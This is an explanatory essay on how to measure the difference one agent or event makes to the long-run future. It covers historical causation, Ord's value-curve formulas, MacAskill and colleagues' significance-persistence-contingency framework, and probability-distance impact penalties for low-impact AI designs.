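# Measuring How Much One Agent or Event Changes the Long-Run Future

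## The future with and without an agent

A counterfactual-difference measure quantifies how much an agent or event changes the future. It compares the future with the agent or event to the future that would have unfolded without it, and the gap between them is the counterfactual difference. The agent may be a person, a government, a firm or a machine, and the event may be a battle, an invention or a single vote. Some measures express the gap in units of value, such as human welfare gained or lost. Others leave value out and express it as a distance between two sets of probabilities about what the world will be like. The subject belongs to ethics, the philosophy of causation and the study of the long-term future, and people want such a measure for different purposes.

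Historians want such a measure so they can rank causes. They may agree that barbarian invasions and internal decay both contributed to the fall of Rome and still argue over which contributed more. The historian E. H. Carr thought that "every historical argument revolves around the question of the priority of causes", and Northcott (2008) starts from that line in *Weighted Explanations in History*. He complains that historians seldom spell out what "more important" means, which makes it unclear what evidence would settle a dispute. He proposes that a cause is as important as the difference it made to the effect.

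A philanthropist with a limited budget faces a similar question about future events. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to estimate how much value an event adds to the world compared with what would otherwise have happened. They connect it to a scheme Holden Karnofsky first proposed for choosing among global problems by their importance, tractability and how much work others already do on them. In their version, importance is the change in the world's expected value per unit of progress on the problem. They concede that the estimates will often be rough, but think they can still inform a choice because events may differ in value by many orders of magnitude. This is reasonable as long as the errors are smaller than those differences.

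Some designers of AI systems want the difference a system makes to be small. Arbital's *Low impact* illustrates why with the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted brooms multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact system would fill the cauldron and otherwise leave the world mostly as it was. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes that the system maximise U = u − μR, where u scores the assigned task, R measures the difference between the world with the system switched on and the world without it, and μ sets how heavily that difference counts. The paper bounds u but not R, so that no success at the task can outweigh a large enough disturbance.

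These designers have a reason to prefer a measure that does not depend on value judgments. Naiff and Goel (2023) write in *Low-impact agency* that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act, whatever they thought of its merits. They conjecture that people agree more readily about what is big than about what is good, in which case designers could specify R without first settling ethics. They give no data to support the conjecture.

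### The recipe

The historian, the philanthropist and the designer all use the same five ingredients:

1. an agent or event, E;
2. a baseline, B, which is the "without" world, or set of worlds, used for the comparison;
3. a set of features, F, where a feature is any property of the world that the measure tracks;
4. a date or period, T;
5. a way to compare, d.

The counterfactual difference is then

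d(F at T given E, F at T given B).

Northcott's discussion of the battle of Waterloo illustrates the recipe. He assumes that neither the British nor the Prussians would have beaten Napoleon alone. Let E be the presence of the Prussians, B the same battle without them, F Napoleon's defeat (1 if he loses, 0 if he does not), T the end of the fighting, and d plain subtraction. The Prussians made a difference of 1 − 0 = 1. By the same steps, the British army also made a difference of 1, and would have done so even with ten times as many men. If F is instead the number of French soldiers killed, the larger British army made far more difference than the Prussian one. How much difference an army or any other cause makes can therefore be measured only relative to a stated effect and a stated baseline.

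A comparison of the future with and without an agent must hold everything else fixed. To find out how much a kick accelerates a ball, one compares the ball's motion with and without the kick in the same weather. If a gust of wind arrives along with the kick, the subtraction gives the joint effect of both. An experimenter can keep other conditions fixed in a laboratory, but a historian who asks how many Iraqi children would have died without international sanctions has to estimate the baseline from death rates before the sanctions and from similar countries that escaped them. Northcott maintains that a baseline may have a definite value even if it is hard to estimate, but he grants that nobody can quantify a cause's effect without being able to estimate the baseline.

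Comparing the far future with and without an agent means comparing two guesses. Naiff and Goel therefore include a prediction model among the things a low-impact system needs, along with a default world and a measure of impact. The model has to forecast what will happen if the system acts and what will happen if it does not, and an error in either forecast carries over into the estimate of impact.

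A trajectory is one complete course that the world could take. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Ord draws trajectories as curves that show how much value humanity achieves at each moment, but in the wider sense a trajectory includes everything that happens. Features are the parts of a trajectory that someone has decided to track. MacAskill and his co-authors count any source of value or disvalue as a feature, from a single headache to the survival of civilisation. Armstrong and Levinstein use the term more broadly still, and suggest the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange.

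### Realised and expected difference

Suppose the far future can turn out in only two ways, one worth 100 and the other worth 60. The better outcome has a probability of 0.7 with a certain agent in the world and 0.5 without that agent. The expected value of the future is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88 with the agent and 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 without, so the expected difference is 8. In general, the expected difference is the difference in probabilities or expected value that someone could state in advance.

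However, only one trajectory will happen. The realised difference is the difference between that trajectory and the one that would have happened instead. In this example, it is 0 if the outcome would have been the same either way, +40 if the agent turned a worse future into a better one, and −40 if it did the reverse, so it can never be 8.

The probabilities 0.7 and 0.5 are not enough to determine how likely each of these values is, because that also depends on how outcomes with the agent correspond to outcomes without it. The agent might only rescue futures that would have gone badly, or it might also spoil some that would have gone well.

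| How the two futures pair up | Chance of +40 | Chance of 0 | Chance of −40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never spoils a good future | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 8 |
| The two outcomes are independent | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 8 |
| The agent spoils good futures as often as the probabilities allow | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 8 |

The limits in the table follow from a result in *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022). The paper deals with much smaller stakes, such as a website testing a new design by showing it to some users and the old design to others. If half the users click under each design, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half the users and lost the other half. Kallus proves that the share of people harmed can be no larger than either the probability of the good outcome without the change or the probability of the bad outcome with it. In the example above, those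 are 0.5 and 0.3, so the chance of −40 can be anything from 0 to 0.3. Even unlimited data from such tests would not narrow this range. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a randomised trial shows how outcomes are distributed in each group, but not which "with" and "without" outcomes belong to the same individual.

Kallus can tighten his limits by sorting users according to traits he can observe. This isn't possible for the long-run future, which happens only once and whose other branch nobody sees. Even an observer at the end of time who found that the future had been worth 100 would not know the realised difference. They could rule out a difference of −40, but the chance that the agent had made the difference would still lie anywhere between two in seven and five in seven.

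The pairing may not matter much to someone choosing in advance. As MacAskill and colleagues note, the change in expected value equals the expected change in value, which is why the last column of the table is 8 in every row. Someone who simply maximises expected value can therefore ignore the pairing. But it matters to someone who cares whether an act might spoil a future that would have gone well, because the two probabilities alone don't determine the chance of that.

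The realised difference and the expected difference can also be far apart. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI system that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins by that one vote. The realised difference is a different government. The expected difference is close to nothing, because nobody could have foreseen how the apricots would affect the vote, and many other small things could have changed the result of such a close race. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that the breakfast should not count as high impact, and they base their measures on changes that someone could predict beforehand. This seems right for a designer, since a machine cannot base its choices on consequences that nobody can foresee, though the realised difference might still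 matter to a historian explaining why Alice governed.

### Responsibility, unused power and total value

Northcott's measure covers only causal responsibility, not moral or legal responsibility, though people often infer that an agent deserves credit or blame from the claim that it made a large difference. His illustrative figures for the Nazi seizure of power show why the scores cannot serve as shares of blame. He supposes that a Nazi government had a probability of 0.8 given mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism. Without the unemployment the probability would have been 0.1, without Hitler's charisma 0.2, and without the anti-Semitism 0.3. The differences are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.8 because each factor's effect depended on the others.

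An agent can also be responsible for an outcome without making a difference to it. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, the result is overdetermined, meaning it would have been the same if any one voter had switched sides. But it would be odd to say that nobody was responsible for it. In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern give each of the eleven voters a degree of responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before that voter's ballot became decisive. Blame in their scheme depends on what an agent knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) gives the example of a firing squad of ten in which one marksman has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

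An agent's influence is also harder to assess when it runs through other people's decisions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) considers an AI system that recommends a treatment to a clinician, after which the patient does badly. One can estimate the chance that a different recommendation would have prevented the bad outcome, but that estimate includes the effect of the clinician's response, so it may misrepresent how accountable the AI system is.

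Power is a capacity, so an agent can have a great deal of it without using it. Suppose someone could turn a future worth 100 into one worth 60, and has a 1 per cent chance of ever doing so. The stake is 40 and the expected difference is −0.4. If the person never acts, and nobody else behaves differently because of the threat, the realised difference is 0. An unused nuclear arsenal usually fails the second condition, since other governments plan around it. Some proposals for AI systems measure capacity directly. Naiff and Goel describe one, attainable utility, that scores an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, and they contrast it with measures based only on the state of the world. If an agent gained power but never used it, the action that gained it could score high on attainable utility and low on a measure based only on the state of the world.

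The total value of the future is another separate quantity. Ord writes V for the value of the whole future on its default course and V* for its value after some change, so the change is worth V* − V. He thinks there is a real possibility that V is more than a billion billion times the value of the next century. That would mean there is a great deal to gain or lose, but an agent who could not alter any of it would still make no difference. In the example above, the future with the agent has an expected value of 88, and the agent accounts for 8 of it.

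### What the recipe leaves open

Anyone applying the recipe must first decide how broadly to describe the event, since "the CIA's funding of Bin Laden's network" and "American foreign policy" are different causes with different baselines. The baseline might be a world in which the agent never existed, one in which the agent stops acting today, or one in which somebody else does the same job. The features might be a few things that people value or billions of physical readings. Choosing them is a form of coarse-graining, because worlds with the same values for those features are treated as one. The date might be next year, fifty years from now, or the rest of humanity's existence. The comparison might subtract one value from another, which gives a signed answer, or measure the distance between probability distributions, which has no sign. The person making the comparison also has to decide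 whose model to trust for the probabilities, in a world where chaotic processes such as the weather magnify small disturbances.

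## Measuring the difference in value over time

People who agree on what makes the future good can measure a counterfactual difference in units of value. Ord measures the area between two curves of humanity's value over time, one with an event and one without it. MacAskill and colleagues consider one feature of the world at a time and split the value an event adds through that feature into three factors: significance, persistence and contingency. Both methods subtract one total from another, but they require different assumptions about which values can be added together.

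### The area between two curves

Let v(t) be the value of humanity at time t, in units of value per year. The present is t = 0 and humanity's future ends at t = τ, so τ is also the length of that future. For a classical utilitarian, who counts only happiness and suffering, v(t) is all the happiness in the world at that moment minus all the suffering. Other theories can add art or knowledge to the sum, or subtract something for inequality. The value of the whole future, V, is the area under the curve from 0 to τ:

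V = ∫ v(t) dt = v̄τ

Here v̄ is the average height of the curve. If an event changes the area under humanity's curve from V to V*, the counterfactual difference is V* − V.

Nobody knows the shape of either curve. Ord avoids this problem by analysing four idealised changes whose value depends on only a few facts about the baseline. An advancement brings everything forward by a fixed number of years, and a speed-up makes everything happen faster by a fixed factor. A gain adds the same amount of value at every moment, while an enhancement multiplies the value of every moment by the same factor. Real events are messier, so Ord offers the four as a starting point. Ord posted the manuscript containing these formulas in 2023, and it was published as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025).

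A single hypothetical future can illustrate all four changes. Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it (τ = 1,000,000), roughly the lifespan of a typical species. Its value per year is 1 today (v0 = 1), 10 at the end (vτ = 10) and 5 on average (v̄ = 5), where one unit is the value of one year at today's level. The total value V is then 5 million.

### Advancements

Suppose a burst of progress in every field leaves humanity *a* years ahead of where it would have been, and it stays that far ahead from then on. The new curve is v*(t) = v(t + a), which is the old curve shifted to the left. Ord works out the value of the shift by cutting the baseline into three pieces:

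- A is the area under the next *a* years.
- B is the area from then until the end at τ.
- C is the area under the *a* years that would have followed τ if humanity had survived that long.

Without the advancement, the future is worth V = A + B. With it, humanity skips A. If the end date is fixed, perhaps because the sun burns out, humanity still has τ years to live and spends the last *a* of them on C. So V* = B + C, and V* − V = C − A. When *a* is short, A is close to a rectangle with width *a* and height v0, and C is close to a rectangle with width *a* and height vτ. This gives

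V* − V ≈ (vτ − v0)a.

In the example, a one-year advancement is worth (10 − 1) × 1 = +9, because humanity loses a year at today's level and gains a year at the final level.

The value of an advancement changes if progress also brings humanity's end closer. If humanity would destroy itself with some future technology, inventing everything a year sooner would mean dying out a year sooner. Humanity would skip A without reaching C, so V* = B and V* − V = −A ≈ −v0a. The same one-year advancement is then worth −1. Economists call the end date endogenous if progress can change it and exogenous if it can't.

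B cancels out of both results, so neither the shape of history nor its length affects them, even though an advancement changes every later moment. If the example lasted a billion years and ran between the same two levels, a one-year advancement would still be worth +9 or −1.

Ord calculates that if humanity's value changes by less than 5 per cent a year, the rectangles approximate A and C to within 5 per cent for advancements of up to a year. He expects real advancements to be more like days, since advancing humanity by a full year might take the equivalent of a year's work by everyone alive. However, small errors in A and C can matter a great deal if the two are nearly equal. If vτ were 1.02 instead of 10, the formula would put a one-year advancement at +0.02, but an error of 0.05 in either strip could reverse the sign. Estimating C also requires an assumption about what humanity would have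 been like if it had carried on, because that period never happens in the baseline.

The result for a movable end date depends on which level of value counts as zero. Suppose someone thinks that every figure in the example is 2 too high, so that humanity stands at −1 today and finishes at 8. With a fixed end date, the advancement is still worth 8 − (−1) = 9. With a movable end date, it becomes worth +1, because humanity skips a bad year instead of a good one. Only the movable-date formula therefore requires its user to decide whether humanity's present existence is good or bad on balance.

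### Speed-ups, gains and enhancements

A speed-up of 1 per cent lets humanity do in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. The new curve is v*(t) = v(st), where s is 1.01. In the example, humanity gets through its whole million-year history in 990,099 years. The average value over that time is still 5, so those years are worth 4,950,495. If the end date is fixed, humanity spends the remaining 9,901 years at a level of about 10. This adds 99,010, for a total of 5,049,505, or 49,505 more than the baseline. If the end date is movable, humanity never gets those extra years and loses 49,505. The gain and the loss are equal only because the final value in the example is twice the average.

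Gains and enhancements don't change the timing of history, so it doesn't matter whether the end date is fixed or movable. A gain of 0.01 per year, or 1 per cent of today's value, is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Saving a species or a work of art from permanent destruction might count as a gain if its value is proportional to how long it lasts. An enhancement of 1 per cent is worth 0.01 × 5 × 1,000,000 = 50,000. Ord suggests that improving humanity's values might be an enhancement if those values later become locked in, though he worries that many apparent gains and enhancements would have happened anyway.

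| Change | New curve | V* − V | Size in the example | Result | Grows with duration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, fixed end | v(t + a) | (vτ − v0)a | 1 year | +9 | No |
| Advancement, movable end | v(t + a) | −v0a | 1 year | −1 | No |
| Speed-up, fixed end | v(st) | (vτ − v̄)(1 − 1/s)τ | 1% | +49,505 | Yes |
| Speed-up, movable end | v(st) | −v̄(1 − 1/s)τ | 1% | −49,505 | Yes |
| Gain | v(t) + g | gτ | 0.01 per year | +10,000 | Yes |
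| Enhancement | kv(t) | (k − 1)v̄τ | 1% | +50,000 | Yes |

An event could make several of these changes at once, and Ord combines them in the formula v*(t) = k·v(st + a) + g. But he prefers to study each change separately, because the combined formula makes it harder to see why the future got better or worse. He also allows for effects that fade.

If the future is bad overall, some of these signs reverse. An enhancement then makes the future worse because it multiplies a negative total, while a speed-up with a movable end date makes it better because humanity spends less time in a bad state. A gain improves the future in either case.

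### Comparing the changes

How good the future becomes also affects the value of the four changes differently. A gain of a given size is worth the same however high the curve rises, so it matters less by comparison if the future is much better than today. The value of an enhancement grows with both the average value of the future and its length. The value of a speed-up with a fixed end date grows with the length of the future and with the gap between the future's final and average values. An advancement with a fixed end date is worth nothing if humanity ends at the same level it is at now.

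Ord compares different kinds of change by expressing them as proportions. An advancement with a fixed end date is better than a gain if the time by which it brings history forward is a larger fraction of humanity's remaining lifespan than the gain is of the gap between v0 and vτ. In the example, one year is a millionth of the future, and a gain of 0.000009 per year is a millionth of the gap between 1 and 10. Both changes are worth 9. An enhancement is better than a gain when k − 1 is greater than g/v̄. This comparison doesn't include the duration, so someone could choose between an enhancement and a gain without any idea how long humanity will last.

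Ord also compares the four with reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential. For simplicity, he assumes that the catastrophe happens now or never, and that the future would be worth nothing if it happened. If an intervention multiplies humanity's chance of survival by r, he values it at (r − 1)v̄τ, which has the same form as the value of an enhancement. He gives the case of raising that chance from 80 to 81 per cent, which makes r 81/80, or 1.0125. In the million-year example, this increase is worth 62,500.

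However, the expected value of the future in that case rises from 0.8 × 5 million = 4 million to 0.81 × 5 million = 4.05 million, a difference of only 50,000. The formula gives a larger number because Ord leaves out the 80 per cent chance that humanity survives, since it reduces the value of every other change by the same factor. A 1 per cent enhancement, for instance, would be worth 40,000 in expectation instead of 50,000. The intervention on risk is 1.25 times as valuable as the enhancement on either calculation, but anyone who wants the expected difference itself has to multiply the formula's result by 0.8.

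A one-year advancement with a fixed end date, worth 9, is as valuable as increasing the chance of survival by 1.8 parts in a million. Ord thinks an increase of roughly that size is much more achievable than advancing all of civilisation by a year. The formulas can't be used to check this, because they don't measure how hard each change is to achieve.

Advancements would be worth more if humanity's value grew exponentially until the end. At a growth rate of 1 per cent a year, shifting the curve a year earlier makes every later moment 1 per cent better, so the advancement is as good as a 1 per cent enhancement. But growth at that rate for a million years would multiply humanity's value by a number with more than 4,000 digits. Ord doubts that value could keep growing exponentially for that long, and suggests that growth proportional to the cube of time might be more realistic for a civilisation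 spreading through space. On a cubic curve that starts near zero, the final value is four times the average, so a one-year advancement adds about four parts in a million to the value of a million-year future.

### Does progress bring the end closer?

Whether an advancement is good or bad depends on what eventually ends humanity. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Ord, Forethought, 2024) examines this further. A supervolcanic eruption or the death of the sun would come on the same date whatever humanity did, but nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy might come sooner if progress did. Ord compares advancing progress in the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs earlier but hears one song fewer.

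He objects that the usual case for progress rests on evidence that it has improved people's lives, and this evidence has no bearing on whether progress also shortens humanity's future. He thinks people have missed the problem partly because many models let progress continue for ever. In an infinite future there is always another year to bring forward, so bringing years forward never leaves anyone worse off. He doesn't conclude that progress is bad, or say which sort of ending is more likely.

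The formulas show how likely a fixed end date must be for an advancement to be worthwhile. If the end date is fixed with probability p, a one-year advancement has an expected value of p(vτ − v0) − (1 − p)v0, which simplifies to pvτ − v0. This is positive if p is greater than v0/vτ, or 1 in 10 in the example. So even someone who thinks humanity will probably destroy itself could favour an advancement, if humanity would otherwise finish at a much higher level than today. But a civilisation that dwindled as its sun died might finish below today's level, and then the advancement would be bad for any p.

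An advancement might also let humanity skip some danger. Suppose the coming year carries a small risk of extinction that humanity would never face if it were a year ahead. In the example, avoiding a risk of one in five million is worth one unit, which would cancel out the loss from an advancement with a movable end date. Ord allows for this possibility in his chapter, but in a later essay he cautions that natural extinction risks are low, leaving little for progress to protect humanity from, while progress appears to create larger risks of its own. If so, it might be better to advance some kinds of progress, such as moral and institutional progress, relative to the technologies that create the risks.

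One commenter in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a discussion on the Progress Forum, objected that Ord seems to assume a discount rate of zero. A discount rate gives less weight to later value. At a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a year of value a million years from now counts for practically nothing. The loss at the end then drops out of the calculation, and an advancement is good as long as life improves over the next few thousand years. Ord anticipates this reply in his essay. He thinks it would justify progress only by neglecting the people who live at the end, which he calls troubling.

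Another comment in the discussion gives a better reason for discounting, that humanity may not survive to enjoy later benefits. Ord's chapter leaves this risk out of its formulas, but suggests that assigning probabilities to different end dates could account for it without a discount rate. That seems better for judging progress, because a constant discount rate for extinction assumes that progress doesn't affect the risk, which is the point in dispute.

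### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill and colleagues start with an event, E, and a single feature, F, such as the widespread use of QWERTY keyboards. Let V now stand for the total value that F contributes given E, and T for how long F lasts given E. ΔV and ΔT are the differences that E makes to them, compared with the baseline. The three factors are then

- significance: Sig = ΔV/ΔT
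- persistence: Per = T
- contingency: Con = ΔT/T

Multiplying the three factors gives (ΔV/ΔT) × T × (ΔT/T). T and ΔT cancel, leaving ΔV, so the product is correct by definition. The framework is useful only if people find the factors easier to estimate than ΔV itself.

The paper illustrates this with a feature that could contribute more value in each period than in the one before. The feature exists in all four periods with the event, but would exist only in periods 2 and 3 without it.

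| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the feature exists | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Exists without the event | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exists with the event | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The feature contributes 2 + 4 = 6 without the event and 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 with it, so ΔV is 9. Its duration rises from two periods to four, so ΔT is 2. Significance is 9/2 = 4.5, persistence is 4 and contingency is 2/4 = 0.5. Their product is 4.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 9, which equals ΔV. The values in the two extra periods also add up to 1 + 8 = 9.

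In this version, significance is the average value of the extra time that the event adds. This differs from the feature's average value with the event (15/4 = 3.75) or without it (6/2 = 3). Calculating significance also requires working out the baseline first, so MacAskill and colleagues offer an alternative in which only contingency depends on the baseline. They define significance as V/T, leave persistence as T, and define contingency as ΔV/V.

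| | Original definitions | Alternative definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| Persistence | 4 | 4 |
| Contingency | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Product | 9 | 9 |

The original version of contingency gives 0.5 because half of the feature's duration depends on the event, while the alternative gives 0.6 because 60 per cent of its value does. The two versions agree if the feature contributes the same value in every period and the event doesn't change that value. Otherwise, two people who call a historical event 50 per cent and 60 per cent contingent may agree about everything that happened and be using different definitions.

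### When an event changes value but not duration

MacAskill and colleagues say that their original definitions make most intuitive sense when the main effect of an event is to make a feature last longer. The definitions don't work when the event has no effect on duration. Suppose an event doubles what the feature contributes in periods 2 and 3 but doesn't make it exist at any other time. Its value rises from 6 to 12, so ΔV is 6, but ΔT is 0. Contingency is then 0, even though the event had an effect, and significance is 6/0, which is undefined. The alternative definitions still work, because significance is 12/2 = 6, persistence is 2 and contingency is 6/12 = 0.5, so their product is 6, which equals ΔV.

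A very small change in duration can make the factors uninformative too, even though the product is still right. If the same event also made the feature last an extra hundredth of a period, significance would be about 600 and contingency about 0.005, and neither number would be much use for understanding the feature or the event.

Neither version works for an event that eliminates the feature. V and T are then both 0, so both definitions of contingency require dividing by 0. One way round this is to treat the feature's survival as the event, calculate what that adds, and reverse the sign. If the feature would otherwise have existed in periods 2 and 3, its survival adds 6, so its destruction subtracts 6.

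Whether the original definitions can handle Ord's changes depends on the choice of feature. If the feature is human civilisation and its end date is fixed, none of his four changes affects how long it lasts, so only the alternative definitions can handle them. For the 1 per cent enhancement, significance is 5.05 per year, persistence is a million years and contingency is 50,000/5,050,000, or about 0.0099, which gives 50,000. But suppose the enhancement comes from a better set of values, and the feature is that humanity is guided by them. If they last for a million years with the event and would never have existed without it, the original definitions work. Significance is 0.05 per year, persistence is a million years and contingency is 1, so the product is again 50,000. An analyst who finds that ΔT is 0 may therefore only need to choose a narrower feature.

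Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, describes the framework as a simplified version of the felicific calculus, Jeremy Bentham's method for weighing pleasures and pains. Hyde treats contingency as a version of certainty, one of the items in that calculus. This is a mistake, because an event may be certain to bring about something that would have existed anyway, in which case its contingency is 0. Hyde also observes that the framework omits fecundity, a pleasure's tendency to lead to further pleasures. MacAskill and colleagues do intend to count later effects, but by adding more features to the calculation, each with its own three factors.

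### Multiplying uncertain factors

MacAskill and colleagues warn against multiplying the factors' expected values when the outcome is uncertain, because the expected value of a product is not usually the product of the expected values.

For example, suppose a law contributes one unit of value in each year that it is in force, so its significance is 1. The law is equally likely to be long-lived or short-lived. If it is long-lived, it will last 1,000 years but would have been in force for 900 of them anyway, so its contingency is 0.1. If it is short-lived, it will last 10 years and would not otherwise have existed, so its contingency is 1. The event adds 100 units in the first case and 10 in the second, so the expected difference is 55. Multiplying the expected persistence of 505 years by the expected contingency of 0.55 instead gives about 278, which is about five times the correct figure.

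The product is too high because the longer-lived law is less contingent. This pattern may be common in history, since the forces that make an institution last might also have created it without the event. If instead the long-lived law were fully contingent and the short-lived law had a contingency of 0.1, the expected difference would be 500.5 and the product of about 278 would be too low.

MacAskill and colleagues avoid the error by taking expectations before they divide. If EV is the expected value that the feature contributes and ET is its expected duration, then significance is ΔEV/ΔET, persistence is ET and contingency is ΔET/ET. For the law, these are 1, 505 and 55/505, and their product is 55. The contingency, about 0.11, is much lower than the average contingency of 0.55 because it gives more weight to the case in which the law lasts longer.

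They also offer a version that treats the probability that the feature exists as a separate factor. For small changes in something like a project's funding, it defines contingency as the sum of the percentage changes in significance, persistence and probability. Suppose a feature has a 50 per cent chance of coming about, would last 200 years and would contribute 3 units a year. Its expected value is 0.5 × 200 × 3 = 300. If extra funding would raise the value per year by 1 per cent, the duration by 2 per cent and the probability by 4 per cent (from 0.50 to 0.52), contingency is 7 per cent and the funding adds about 21 units. The exact figure is 21.4, because the three changes also multiply one another. Separating the three changes shows where the funding has its effect, which would be hard to see from a single figure for contingency.

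Ord's formulas apply to one trajectory at a time, and he leaves uncertainty as an extension of the framework. Anyone who adds it has to avoid multiplying the average duration by the average value. Suppose there is an even chance of a future that lasts 1,000 years with an average value of 1 and a future that lasts a million years with an average value of 5. The average duration is 500,500 years and the average of the two values is 3, so multiplying them gives about 1.5 million. The true expected value is about 2.5 million, because the longer future is also the better one. Using the lower figure would undervalue every enhancement by 40 per cent.

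MacAskill and Trammell (2025) avoid this problem in *The basic case for better futures* by approximating the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century and F is the expected value of the future if it does. Since F already takes survival into account, it doesn't matter whether the two are correlated. The product is only an approximation because it leaves out any value that would remain after a catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell argue that increasing F is of comparable priority to increasing S.

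Ord avoids infinite totals by considering only futures that end at some point. But the expected value can be infinite even if humanity is certain to die out, for example if its chance of surviving a given length of time only halves each time that length doubles. Every enhancement, however small, would then have infinite expected value. Ord is optimistic that a number system with infinities of different sizes could solve some of these problems, but he doesn't work this out in the chapter.

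### Adding moments and adding features

Ord's framework only works if value can be assigned to particular times and then added up over time. Several theories of population ethics allow this. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, and the critical-level view does the same after subtracting a fixed amount for each person. A version of the average view also fits, which takes the average wellbeing of the people alive at each moment and adds up those averages over time. But the framework excludes the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives.

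For example, suppose 100 people live in one period with a wellbeing of 10 each, and another 100 live in the next period with a wellbeing of 6 each. The average is 8. If a third group of 100 then lives with a wellbeing of 6 each, the average falls to about 7.3, so the third period makes history worse. But if it had been the only period, its value would have been 6. The third period therefore has no fixed value, because what it adds depends on who lived before. The same problem arises on views that give each additional person less weight as the number of people who have ever lived increases.

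Because only the area counts, the framework also gives no weight to the order of events. A history rising steadily from 1 to 10 has the same value as one falling steadily from 10 to 1. Someone who thinks improvement is better than decline, even when the individual moments are equally good, would have to reject the framework or count improvement as a good thing at the time it happens. Ord accepts that the framework leaves out moral considerations unrelated to value, such as unbreakable rules, and says it only shows how much value is at stake.

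MacAskill and colleagues' definitions are less restrictive about time. V is the total value that a feature contributes, and the definitions don't require calculating it by adding up separate moments. They do so in their four-period example, but one could also calculate ΔV for a feature on the view that only the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives matters. They make an additional assumption when they calculate an event's overall value by adding up its effects on separate features. This works only if the value of the world is the sum of what each feature contributes.

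Features often interact, however. Suppose a society is worth 0 with neither free speech nor good universities, 10 with only one of them, and 30 with both. Removing either one from a society that has both would lower its value by 20. If each is therefore credited with 20, their contributions add up to 40, more than the society's total value of 30. Northcott's figures for the causes of the Nazi seizure of power add up to more than 1 for the same reason. An analyst could treat free speech and good universities as a single feature worth 30, but would first have to know that they interact. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that it may often be difficult to find features whose values simply add up. Ord avoids this double counting because v(t) includes everything of value at a given moment, but calculating v(t) still requires deciding what free speech and good universities are worth together.

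## Measuring the distance between two probability distributions

People who disagree about what makes the future good can still ask how different an agent makes it. Suppose a forecaster sorts all the worlds that might exist in 2100 into classes, and estimates how probable each class is with the agent and without it. Let P(A) be the probability of class A with the agent, and Q(A) its probability without. A distance between P and Q reduces the two lists of probabilities to one number, which is zero if the agent leaves every probability unchanged. There are several such distances, and the choice between them can determine whether an agent appears to change almost everything or almost nothing.

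### The largest gap in any class

Armstrong and Levinstein propose several definitions of R, their penalty for an AI system's effect on the world. In each, P describes the future if the system comes on and Q the future if it never does. One is the maximum norm:

R = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

R is the largest absolute difference between P(A) and Q(A) across all classes A. In the earlier example of a future worth either 100 or 60, the better outcome had a probability of 0.7 with the agent and 0.5 without. The absolute difference is 0.2 for both outcomes, so R is 0.2.

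With more variables, a class is a combination of values, one for each variable on the designer's list. The maximum norm compares single combinations, not groups of them.

### How much evidence an observer needs

Armstrong and Levinstein base another definition on detectability. They imagine someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record. If nobody today could tell from all the available evidence whether this person had existed, the person probably had very little impact.

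To apply this to an AI system, they imagine an ideal observer examining a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on, to determine whether the system was ever turned on. They would like the expected value of |P(g) − Q(g)| to be zero, where g is what the observer finds. However, an observer who could see everything might always detect the system. They therefore suggest giving the observer a random fraction ρ of the data, and define R as the smallest ρ for which the expected value of P(g)/Q(g), or of Q(g)/P(g), is more than 10. They admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

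For example, suppose the slice contains 10,000 independent records, and each has a certain mark with probability 0.6 if the system came on and 0.5 if it didn't. A marked record is 1.2 times as probable with the system as without it, and an unmarked record is 0.8 times as probable. If the system did come on, the expected ratio for one record is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. For n records it is 1.04ⁿ, which passes 10 at the 59th record, so the observer needs 59 of the 10,000 records and R is 0.0059. If the system had raised the probability of a mark only to 0.51, the observer would need 5,758 records, and R would be about 0.58.

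Because this R is larger when the system does less, putting it straight into the formula U = u − μR would reward the system for leaving more evidence. A designer would have to use something like 1 − R instead. R is also undefined if even the complete data leave the ratio below 10. And evidence that an agent existed doesn't show that it mattered. For example, a harmless machine that engraved its serial number on every paving stone in Europe would be very easy to detect.

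### Total variation

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event, where an event can be any group of classes S:

TV = max |P(S) − Q(S)| = ½ Σ |P(A) − Q(A)|

The two formulas agree because the largest difference comes from grouping all the classes that the agent makes more probable. The result is always between 0 and 1. In an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong considered adding up the gaps, which gives twice the total variation.

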